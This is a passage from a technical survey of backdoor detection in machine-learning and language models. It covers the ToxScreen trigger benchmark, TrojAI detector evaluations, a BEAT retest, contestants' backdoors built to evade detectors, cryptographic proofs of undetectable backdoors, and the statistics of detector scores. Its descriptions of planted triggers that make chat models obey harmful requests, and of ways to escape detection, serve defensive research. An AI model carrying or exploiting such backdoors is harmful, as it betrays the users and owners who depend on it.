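If a classifier misidentifies 30% of military facilities photographed between 8 and 9 in the morning and 10% of those photographed at other times, the effect is 20 percentage points. The evaluators divided the effect by the variation expected from chance to get a z-score. In a classifier of satellite images, the z-score for military facilities between 8 and 9 was 14.3 in magnitude. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it could still be small, because z-scores grow with the number of images. The evaluators also tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result. They have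 not yet tested whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

The final report defines natural Trojans in language models but doesn't count any. It suggests that a model trained on biased text might give toxic answers to certain wordings. Its language-model experiments cover only planted triggers. In Gemma 2 models with 9 billion parameters, the words "thick" and "seriously" each drew more attention in the model backdoored with that word than in a clean model. The comparison used five prompts per word and doesn't show whether an accidental trigger would draw attention in the same way.

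### Triggers and jailbreaks in ToxScreen

Jailbreaks are another source of false alarms in chat models. If a string makes a model obey harmful requests, it could be a planted trigger or a jailbreak that would work without any backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an inspector can find the planted trigger among such strings. Its benchmark, released in July, contains about 800 backdoored models built from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

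The backdoors have four kinds of target behaviour:

- obeying harmful requests
- labelling harmful prompts as safe
- answering in a strongly negative tone
- speaking negatively about one person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up

For the first three, the triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", Gen-Z slang and references to Joe Biden. In the fourth, the trigger is Musk. Each configuration has a clean control, a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples.

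The inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. The simplest method in the study, a brute-force sweep, adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to each of about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce that behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million queries per model.

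The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test configurations and in the top three in 17. The inspector had two advantages that a real one would lack, because the experimenters added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had been in training. Even so, the results were often ambiguous:

| Model and target behaviour | Rank of planted trigger | Other candidates |
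|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, obeying harmful requests | 1 (worked on 97% of prompts) | The median candidate worked on 53% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, labelling harmful prompts safe | 1 | 97% of random candidates also changed the label |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion, labelling harmful prompts safe | 23 | 22 candidates did better |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, obeying harmful requests | 345 | 344 candidates did better |

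Hughes and colleagues treat the other successful candidates as jailbreaks. But the strongest mislabelling backdoor in Qwen3 gave the wrong label on only 1% of prompts when nothing was added, so the model may instead have learned to respond to any extra token, much as other backdoored models respond to fragments of their triggers.

The gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger, which was the only result scored as a success. The main one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adjusts a five-token string until the model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". Any jailbreak can produce that effect, so the search can meet its objective without finding the attacker's string. A variant that also pushed the model's activations away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

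### Using curvature to tell them apart

Hughes and colleagues suspected that triggers and jailbreaks suppress refusal in different ways. They first measure how strongly a model is inclined to refuse a prompt *x*, using its activations *h* at one layer and a direction *d̂* associated with refusal. They then measure how much a change in the prompt alters the influence of the weights θ on that refusal score:

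$$B(\theta,x)=\langle h_l(\theta,x),\,\hat d\,\rangle \qquad \sigma_1(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\| \qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

The double bars mean the largest singular value of the matrix of second derivatives. The ratio ρ compares *x*_c, the prompt with the candidate string *c* added, to *x*_∅, the prompt without it. A low ρ means the candidate has disconnected the refusal score from the weights that normally produce it.

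Suppose the refusal score is *B* = θ*x*, so its second derivative is 1. A jailbreak might subtract a fixed amount, giving θ*x* − 2. This lowers the score but leaves the second derivative at 1, so ρ is 1. A trigger that bypasses most of the refusal mechanism might give 0.2θ*x*, which also lowers the score but reduces ρ to 0.2.

In the experiment, the inspector keeps only candidates that produce the target behaviour on at least 30% of prompts and have a ρ of 0.80 or less, though the description of the method gives the ρ threshold as 0.70. Hughes and colleagues report that the ρ condition removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. They don't give the number of false candidates before and after applying it, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The published comparison covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how many strings would pass both tests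 in a clean one.

In an accompanying post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a scan that combined curvature with the refusal score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time overall, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. The plain sweep, which tries every token, ranked the trigger first in half of its configurations, so the curvature scan's advantage over gradient search is little evidence that it beats the plain sweep.

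Strings that nobody planted can also pass the test. One Llama model learned to obey harmful requests containing phrases that refer to Joe Biden. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, on up to 97% of prompts, with a ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. An inspector who found one of these names would be right that the model has a backdoor but could be wrong about which politician the attacker chose.

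### How the clean controls scored

In the sweep, no token stood out in the clean controls the way the planted triggers did in the models that were successfully backdoored. Hughes and colleagues don't calculate a false positive rate from this, which would require a rule for deciding when a token stands out enough to be flagged.

Hughes and colleagues also compared the backdoored models with the controls on four standard benchmarks. Average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered these scores, and those that made the model negative raised them. They suggest that an unusual TruthfulQA score could be a warning sign, but the inspector in their scenario has no clean control, so it is hard to tell what score would be unusual.

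The study also argues that a model that is easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. Even without a trigger, the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models with the strongest refusal backdoors obeyed 23% and 45% of harmful requests. This compliance is a good reason not to deploy them, but poor safety training could also cause it. The workshop version of the study, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

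### Behaviour and intent

Some conditional behaviour is deliberate and harmless. Hughes and colleagues point out that a prompt starting with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically similar to a backdoor. They expect a search for arbitrary backdoors to return many false positives of this kind, which is partly why they assume the inspector knows which behaviour to look for. Developers also sometimes plant real triggers, such as the harmless Latin phrase in Gaperon studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

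Censorship is harder to classify as a true or false alarm. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied activation matching to Qwen2.5's chat model, prompts about topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked high. If the developers trained the model to treat these topics differently without telling users, the detector correctly found a hidden behaviour. The result would be a false alarm only if the inspector was looking for tampering by an outside attacker.

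| Example | What an inspector can observe | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|
| "Tomatoes" in a film review | One word changes most verdicts | Nobody intended it |
| "Pls" in a ToxScreen model | One word makes the model obey harmful requests | Experimenters imitating an attacker |
| Latin phrase in Gaperon | The model switches from English to French | The developers, for research |
| Political topics in Qwen2.5 | The chat model's activations differ from the base model's | Later training, for reasons the test can't show |

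The observations in the middle column describe behaviour, so other people can check them by running the same tests. Attributing the behaviour to an attacker is a claim about intent, which needs different evidence.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without assumptions about what the data should look like, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally. The model and its training data may therefore not be enough to tell whether an attack took place. Suppose that 2% of the speed limit signs in a dataset have a yellow square on them. An attacker could have added the squares to the pictures, or a road crew could have put yellow stickers on real signs. If the resulting pictures are identical, so is the trained model, and no test of the pictures or the model can reveal which happened. The paper's detector assumes that the backdoor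 is the strongest feature in the data, but clean data also has a strongest feature, which the detector could mistake for a backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that anyone may be able to exploit a natural weakness, while the backdoors it constructs work only for someone with a secret key. But an inspector who finds a string that exploits a model can't tell from the string alone whether someone planted it as a secret trigger.

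Evidence of intent therefore has to come mostly from the model's history. Poisoned examples with hostile answers, whether leaked by the model or found in its training data, are much harder to explain as accidents than a word that happens to change a classifier's output. Records of who supplied the data or edited the weights can help identify the person responsible. An inspector with only a working trigger can say that the model is exploitable, and the owner may need to fix it whoever caused it. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" for accidental weaknesses because "Trojan" implies deliberate manipulation.

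## Backdoors that detectors miss, and proofs that some cannot be found

A detector can also miss a backdoor. In published tests, this happens mostly when the backdoor differs from those the detector's developers had worked with. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

TrojAI's evaluators tested whether the teams' detectors recognised backdoors in general or only those in one round of the competition. They took detectors from three rounds of image classifiers, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each detector on the models from the other two rounds. They scored the detectors by cross-entropy, and the programme's target was about 0.35 or lower.

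Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked well only on models from their own round. A December detector from the University of California, San Diego, and ARM did well on the December models and poorly on the others. Detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers team generalized better over time. Their August detectors did poorly on the February models, but some of their February detectors did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. SRI International's February detectors did well on the February models and poorly on those from both earlier rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, and adapting a method to another kind of AI took the teams a lot of extra work.

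The evaluators also compared each February detector's scores on the training, test and holdout models. Three early versions from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, so they had largely memorised their examples. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and was its first to meet the target. Detectors did not score much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so the teams had not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions.

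A detector that scores well on new models has still been tested on only a small fraction of the models an attacker could build. The settings that mattered in the February round allow about 900 million different models, and the evaluators could analyse about 300. Among 14 good detectors, changing the architecture shifted accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. Backdoored models that responded less accurately to triggered images were harder to detect.

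### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor with a low attack success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If it works 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Such a backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples. TrojAI's official tests excluded models with low attack success rates, so the evaluators later examined models that had failed the entry requirements.

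In a round on question answering, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, where 1 is a perfect result for the attacker. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the evaluators ran every team's detectors on the rejected models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. The size of the drop had little to do with a detector's original performance.

Large language models gave a worse result. The evaluators required every trigger in an official model to work more than 95% of the time, and they found twelve otherwise suitable models whose triggers all fell below that. Four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the official models, but their scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to estimate how much performance typically drops. The BAIT detector, for example, could do worse on weaker backdoors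 because it relies on the model predicting the hidden response with high probability.

A backdoor's attack success rate also only partly predicts how easy it is to detect. On models from the same round, linear probes had an average best AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's response always came right after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Backdoors that worked more often tended to be easier to detect in the first group (correlation 0.48) but slightly harder to detect in the second (−0.20).

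### How strongly the model learned the backdoor

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested whether detection depends on how intensively a model trains on the poisoned data. Benchmark backdoors are usually planted with ordinary training settings. An attacker has no reason to keep to these settings, because they need to train the model only once and the backdoor only has to work well enough.

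The experiment used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The experiment tested three detectors: PICCOLO and DBS, which search for trigger words, and a classifier that uses statistics of the model's weights. On 140 TrojAI models, PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored models and flagged 4% of the clean ones. DBS had caught 69% and flagged 17%, and the weight classifier had caught 69% and flagged none.

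Yan and colleagues then compared ordinary training with much lighter and much heavier training, in 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Lighter and heavier training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review models even with ordinary training, a weakness that was not apparent from its average score on the TrojAI models.

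The detectors failed for different reasons. PICCOLO did worse on lightly trained models. Trigger inversion searches for an input with a low loss, but in one case the loss at the real trigger was about 5.0 after light training, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search that reached the trigger would probably not have identified it. Heavier training hurt DBS and the weight classifier more than light training did. For DBS, it left the loss almost flat around the trigger, so the gradients could not guide the search. For the classifier, it moved the weights far from those of the models the classifier was trained on.

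These results come from one small model and two classification tasks, so they don't show how much training intensity matters for chat models. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities when developing a detector, which should help with the cases they found. Detectors would still miss some backdoored models, since Microsoft's scanner missed models that differed from ones it detected only in their random seed.

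### A retest of BEAT

BEAT is a detector that checks each prompt as it arrives, using only queries to the model. It adds a harmful question to the prompt and measures how much the model's answers to that question change. The change should be large if the model normally refuses the question but a trigger in the prompt makes it obey. In its developers' tests, BEAT had an average AUC of 99.6% on chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were backdoored to obey harmful requests.

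Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested BEAT on smaller models and on a different kind of backdoor, which makes a model give the wrong label to film reviews or news stories. They also tried it on backdoors of the kind it was designed for. The table gives the AUC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones:

| Model | Wrong film-review label | Wrong news label | Obeying harmful requests |
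|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, chat version | Not tested | Not tested | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, chat version | Not tested | Not tested | 0.49 |

Even where BEAT reached an AUC of 0.93, it was of little practical use. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean prompts, it caught between 0% and 2% of triggered prompts in every test, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would have caught. AUC averages over every possible threshold, so it can be high even when a few clean prompts score above nearly all the triggered ones.

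Li and colleagues attribute the failures on wrong labels to a mismatch between detector and backdoor, since a trigger that changes a label need not affect how the model responds to a harmful question. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because BEAT also did badly on the backdoors it was designed for. Three of the five models in that test had no safety training, so they lacked the reliable refusals that BEAT depends on. In a separate test of the same attack, the smallest model obeyed 78% of harmful requests without any trigger, which left little for the trigger to change. On two of these models, BEAT ranked nearly all the prompts in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would have separated the prompts well, but a user would not know when to do that.

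The test closest to the original used the chat version of Llama and gave an AUC of 0.74. That model was less than half the size of those in the original study, and the test used only 50 clean and 50 triggered prompts. The retest therefore shows that BEAT's published accuracy does not hold for small models, but it doesn't contradict the original result on larger ones.

### When the attacker designs for the detector

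The backdoors discussed so far were not built specifically to defeat the detectors under test, except in attacks that some detectors' own developers tried. The first Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2022, asked one group of contestants to build backdoors that would. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that contestants trained 200 backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, with attack success rates above 97%, and the organisers ran three existing detectors on them. The best of the three had an AUC of 0.94 on ordinary backdoors, but between 0.49 and 0.54 on the three winning entries.

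Part of this drop came from a flaw in the scoring. The contest rewarded an AUC below 0.5, although an inspector could reverse such a detector's scores and do better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues say that, after allowing for this flaw, all the winning entries were still harder to detect than the organisers' own hard-to-detect backdoors. MNTD, one of the three existing detectors, learns from examples. It did no better than chance on the winning entries, even though the organisers trained it on other models from the same entry.

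The organisers then used one of the three best evasion methods to train 1,000 new digit classifiers, about half of them backdoored, and invited contestants to identify the backdoored ones. Three well-known detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while new detectors from the contestants scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.997. One of the two perfect detectors analysed the weights directly, so the backdoors had left strong evidence there even though the existing detectors missed them.

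Locating the trigger was harder than detecting the backdoor. In a separate contest on image classifiers known to have backdoors, the best entry's guess at the trigger's position overlapped the real one by 28% (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered).

In the final round, the defenders knew that a particular evasion method was in use and could train on examples of it, advantages that a buyer facing a new method would not have. The models were also tiny by current standards, and weight analysis loses accuracy as models grow. The competition therefore shows only that a backdoor can fool today's detectors and still be detectable. It does not settle whether any backdoor could fool every possible detector, which is a mathematical question.

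### What cryptography can hide

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) consider a customer who pays a supplier to train a classifier. The supplier secretly keeps a key that lets them change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

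$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{clean model})=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here *n* is a security setting, similar to the length of a password, and negl(*n*) shrinks faster than any power of 1/*n*. "A reasonable time" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of *n*. The left side is the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate, so a test that flags 90% of backdoored models would have to flag almost exactly 90% of clean ones. Its AUC would be about 0.5, and the customer would learn almost nothing from it.

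Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier and hide it from customers who can only send queries. Finding even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ would take an impossibly long time. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. Someone who has seen several triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, so blocking the known triggers would leave the backdoor usable. The proof does not show that the backdoor stays hidden from a customer who can read the weights.

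Their second result covers a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model. One is a simple classifier that reads random Fourier features, which turn each input into a list of random waves. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both, the supplier has to control the random choices made at the start but can then train normally on clean data, so an audit of the data would find nothing.

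These proofs rest on stronger assumptions. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That problem is hard if certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard, and cryptographers also base codes meant to resist quantum computers on those grid problems. The proof for the network assumes that no fast method can find a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of random data. Researchers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

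### Defendability

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024), in *Backdoor defense, unlearnability and obfuscation*, ask which kinds of model allow a defender to recognise a triggered input. The defender has the whole model and sees each input before acting on the model's answer.

They define this as a game over a class of functions *F*, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

1. The attacker picks a clean function *f* from *F* and a distribution *D* of ordinary inputs.
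2. A random draw from *D* fixes the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from *F* that satisfies the two conditions below.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input from *D*, or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*) \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker must therefore change the answer at the trigger while changing almost nothing else. The class is defendable if some strategy lets the defender answer correctly with high probability when ε is small enough, and efficiently defendable if that strategy also runs in a reasonable time. The random trigger makes defence possible, because the attacker cannot choose an input at which a changed answer would look natural.

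For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, but not in general when it is larger. For example, the simple class of rules that answer "yes" above some cut-off on a line has VC dimension 1 and is easy to defend. An attacker can change the answer at *x*\* only by moving the cut-off past it, which also changes the answer for every input in between, so a random trigger is almost never close enough to the cut-off.

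Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computing time can still detect backdoor triggers if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast program can reproduce any function in it from examples. The defender labels some random inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh copy on them, and compares the two on the input in question. With 1,000 examples and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the examples have at most a 0.1% chance of including a changed answer, so the copy almost always learns the clean function. If the copy is wrong on 1% of inputs, the defender misses a trigger at most about 1.1% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean inputs.

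Defending a model against backdoors can also be easier than learning it. Nobody knows a fast way to learn decision trees from examples in general, but a defender can protect them when inputs are uniformly random. Consider a tree with 1,000 end points in which each question splits the remaining inputs in half. A random input needs more than 20 questions less than 0.1% of the time. For a backdoor to change only one input in 10¹⁵, the triggered input has to reach an end point about 30 questions deep, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions.

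The negative result applies to polynomial-size circuits, which cover essentially every program that runs in a reasonable time. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. Under these assumptions, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, so a defender who has the complete program and the trigger may still be unable to tell that anything is wrong.

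### Why the proofs do not settle practical cases

The theorems prove that some backdoors are undetectable, but they do not prove this for backdoors planted by poisoning. An attacker who slips documents into a training set does not choose the model's weights or its random starting values. Ordinary training determines how the model stores the backdoor, and the detection rates in earlier tests show that such backdoors often leave detectable traces.

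The proof that a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who has the weights covers two simple kinds of classifier, whereas a language model has many layers, all of which change during training. The result for circuits lets the attacker choose any program of a given size, including deliberately scrambled ones. Nobody has shown that trained networks hide information the way scrambled programs do.

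The encouraging theorems are equally hard to apply. Training a fresh copy to check a language model would take about as much computation as training the original, and no theorem guarantees that the copy would learn the same function. Real attackers choose their own triggers, which the game does not allow. The game also does not cover a backdoor that activates whenever the year is 2024, because once that year arrives, the backdoor changes the model's behavior on far more than a tiny share of inputs.

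If their assumptions hold, the proofs show that no detector can work on every possible model. A clean result is therefore informative only for the kinds of backdoor and model on which the detector has been shown to work. Better engineering can widen that range, but not to every model.

### Repair without detection

An owner may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can stop any backdoor from working. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop this approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their methods access the suspect model only through queries and work even on undetectable backdoors, but they require some information about the correct answers.

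The simplest case is a model that should compute a linear rule, such as *f*(*x*) = 2*x*. Suppose that the model is right on nearly all inputs but that an attacker has made it answer 100 when *x* is 3. The owner never asks about 3 directly. They pick a random number, say 5, ask the model about 8 and 5, and subtract the answers:

$$f(3) = f(3+5) - f(5) = 16 - 10 = 6$$

Because the number is random, the attacker cannot predict the questions. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and both questions look like ordinary inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the median makes errors much rarer. A similar method works when the correct answers follow a polynomial.

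Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also describe a way to build a replacement model with no backdoors. The method assumes that the correct answers depend mainly on a few simple patterns, such as whether certain bits of the input contain an odd number of ones.

The 2022 paper proposed another remedy, which replaces each of the model's answers with the average of its answers to copies of the input with small random alterations. It assumes that the correct answer changes little between similar inputs and that the random alterations are at least as large as the attacker's. The owner doesn't know how large the attacker's alterations are, and random alterations that are too large also distort the correct answers.

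All these methods rely on a known relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, and no formula recovers the answer to one question from the answers to randomly altered versions of it. The guarantees therefore do not extend to chat models.

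## Turning a detector's score into a probability

An owner who cannot repair a model without first finding the backdoor must judge how likely the model is to have one. Few detectors estimate this probability directly. Many return an anomaly score, which measures how unusual something in the model looks. Some convert the score into a p-value, the chance that a clean model would look at least that unusual. The probability that the model has a backdoor also depends on how often the detector catches real backdoors and how common they are.

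### From an anomaly score to a p-value

Neural Cleanse flags a model if any class has an unusually small patch, with an index above 2. If patch sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would meet that test. But the detector checks every class, so a clean model has many chances to fail. With ten classes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{10} \approx 0.21$$

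With 43 classes, it is about 63%. The same index can therefore be strong evidence in one model and weak evidence in another.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built a correction for this into their test. Their detector looks for triggers too faint for people to see. For each pair of classes *s* and *t*, it finds a small change that moves at least 80% of the images of class *s* into class *t*. It then takes the reciprocal of the size of that change, so that an attacked pair gives an unusually large value *r*. A classifier with *K* classes has *K*(*K* − 1) pairs, or 90 for ten classes. The p-value is the chance that the largest of that many clean values would be at least as large as the largest one observed:

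$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

Here *G*(*r*) is the share of clean values at or below *r*. Suppose only 1% of clean values are at least as large as the largest one observed. With 90 pairs, *p* is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.60, because 90 clean pairs will often include a value that large. To bring *p* below 0.05, the largest value must exceed about 99.94% of clean values.

The inspector has to estimate *G* from the suspect model, which may contain a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker has a single target class, so a backdoor can distort at most *K* − 1 values. They exclude the *K* − 1 largest values and fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail, to the rest. The fit accounts for the excluded values, because otherwise the tail would be too short and clean models would look suspicious.

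Later papers vary the formula. *L-RED* (2020) uses one value per target class, so the exponent is just *K*. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) first calculates a p-value for each class, then corrects the smallest one for the number of classes:

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})^K$$

If the smallest of ten p-values is 0.01, the corrected value is about 0.10.

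When the fitted curve is right, clean models have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.05 wrongly flags 5% of them. Xiang and colleagues compared their detector with four versions of Neural Cleanse on classifiers of ten kinds of object, with 25 models in each group:

| Models | Order-statistic p-value below 0.05 | Neural Cleanse index above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Flagged 0% | Flagged 4–28% |
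| Trigger of a few pixels, one source class | Caught 92% | Caught 36–56% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, one source class | Caught 92% | Caught 16–64% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, all source classes | Caught 100% | Caught 88–100% |

Three of the four versions of Neural Cleanse flagged between 16% and 28% of clean models, close to the 21% that the simple calculation gives for ten classes. Neural Cleanse's low detection rates in two groups are less surprising, since it assumes that a trigger works on images from every other class. No false alarms in 25 models is consistent with any true rate up to about 11%, including 5%. The p-value also depends on the shape of the fitted curve far out in its tail, where a ten-class model provides little data, and *L-RED* has only nine values to fit.

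Even an accurate p-value is not the probability that a model is clean. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 classifiers have a backdoor, and that a detector that flags p-values below 0.05 catches nine of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only nine of the 59 flagged models, or about 15%, have a backdoor.

### How TrojAI graded probabilities

TrojAI first graded its detectors' probabilities by cross-entropy:

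$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\big]$$

For model *i*, *q* is the detector's probability, and *y* is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores ln 2, or 0.693. Giving a clean model a probability of 90% costs 2.3, giving it 99.9% costs 6.9, and giving it 100% costs infinity. The AUC ignores all this. In this invented example, two detectors rank four models identically:

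| Model | Truth | Overconfident detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Backdoored | 99% | 70% |
| B | Clean | 98% | 60% |
| C | Backdoored | 2% | 40% |
| D | Clean | 1% | 30% |
| AUC | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy | | 1.96 | 0.64 |

The same problem explains how the International Computer Science Institute's weight-statistics detector got an AUC of 0.72 in round 18 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than always answering 50%.

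Reese and colleagues say that many early detectors usually put models on the correct side of 50% but gave badly calibrated probabilities. The leaderboard also showed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and the squared difference for any one model is at most 1, which limits the penalty for overconfidence. The programme later moved to the AUC, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities, although an owner deciding about one model needs them.

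### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if about 30% of the models it scores at 30% have a backdoor, and likewise for every other score. Checking this requires grouping models by score and counting the backdoored ones in each group, which takes a lot of models. If the detector is calibrated, a group of 100 models scored at 30% would usually contain between 21 and 39 backdoored ones. A group of ten could easily contain anywhere from one to six, so the check would reveal only gross errors.

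An inspector can recalibrate a detector using models whose status is known and that played no part in building it. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve to the scores:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}} \qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the detector's original probability and *q* is the corrected one. If *a* is below 1, the curve pulls overconfident probabilities toward the middle, while *b* raises or lowers all of them. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, 99% becomes 91% and 90% becomes 75%. Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps the models in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises, but it needs more models to fit.

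The corrected probabilities are only reliable for models like the ones in the calibration set. Khilar found this with a detector that reads weights and flags any model scoring above the highest-scoring clean model in a comparison group. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar had measured the original false positive rate only on models trained with one recipe, and now recommends a normalised version of the score. In the experiments on Qwen models, the threshold was set using a single clean model. If a threshold is just one clean model's score, the next similar clean model has an even chance of exceeding it.

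Calibration also depends on how common backdoors are in the calibration set. About half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor. Suppose a detector calibrated on such a mix gives a model a 90% probability of having one, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the models an owner might download have a backdoor, the odds before the test are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%.

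### Bayes' rule and the Microsoft scanner

That correction is an example of Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{backdoored})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{backdoored})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{clean})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a positive result, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For a negative result, it is the share of backdoored models the detector misses divided by the share of clean models it passes.

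The Microsoft scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 88% of the models with a fixed hidden response (36 of 41) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Taking the false positive rate as zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite, so that one positive result would prove a backdoor however rare backdoors are. Thirteen models can't justify that. The 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is the value *f* at which 13 clean results in a row would have a 5% chance:

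$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.21$$

Suppose that 1% of models like the suspect have a backdoor. Among 10,000 such models, 100 have one, and the scanner flags 88 of them. If the false positive rate is at its upper limit, the scanner also flags about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean models, so a flagged model has a 4% probability of having a backdoor (a likelihood ratio of about 4). If the false positive rate is actually 1%, the scanner flags 99 clean models, and the probability is 47% (a likelihood ratio of about 88). After a negative result, the probability falls from 1% to between 0.12% and 0.16%.

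The same calculation for other prior probabilities gives:

| Probability before the scan | After a positive result, false positive rate 21% | After a positive result, false positive rate 1% | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% | 0.012–0.015% |
| 1% | 4% | 47% | 0.12–0.16% |
| 10% | 32% | 91% | 1.4–1.7% |
| 50% | 81% | 99% | 11–13% |

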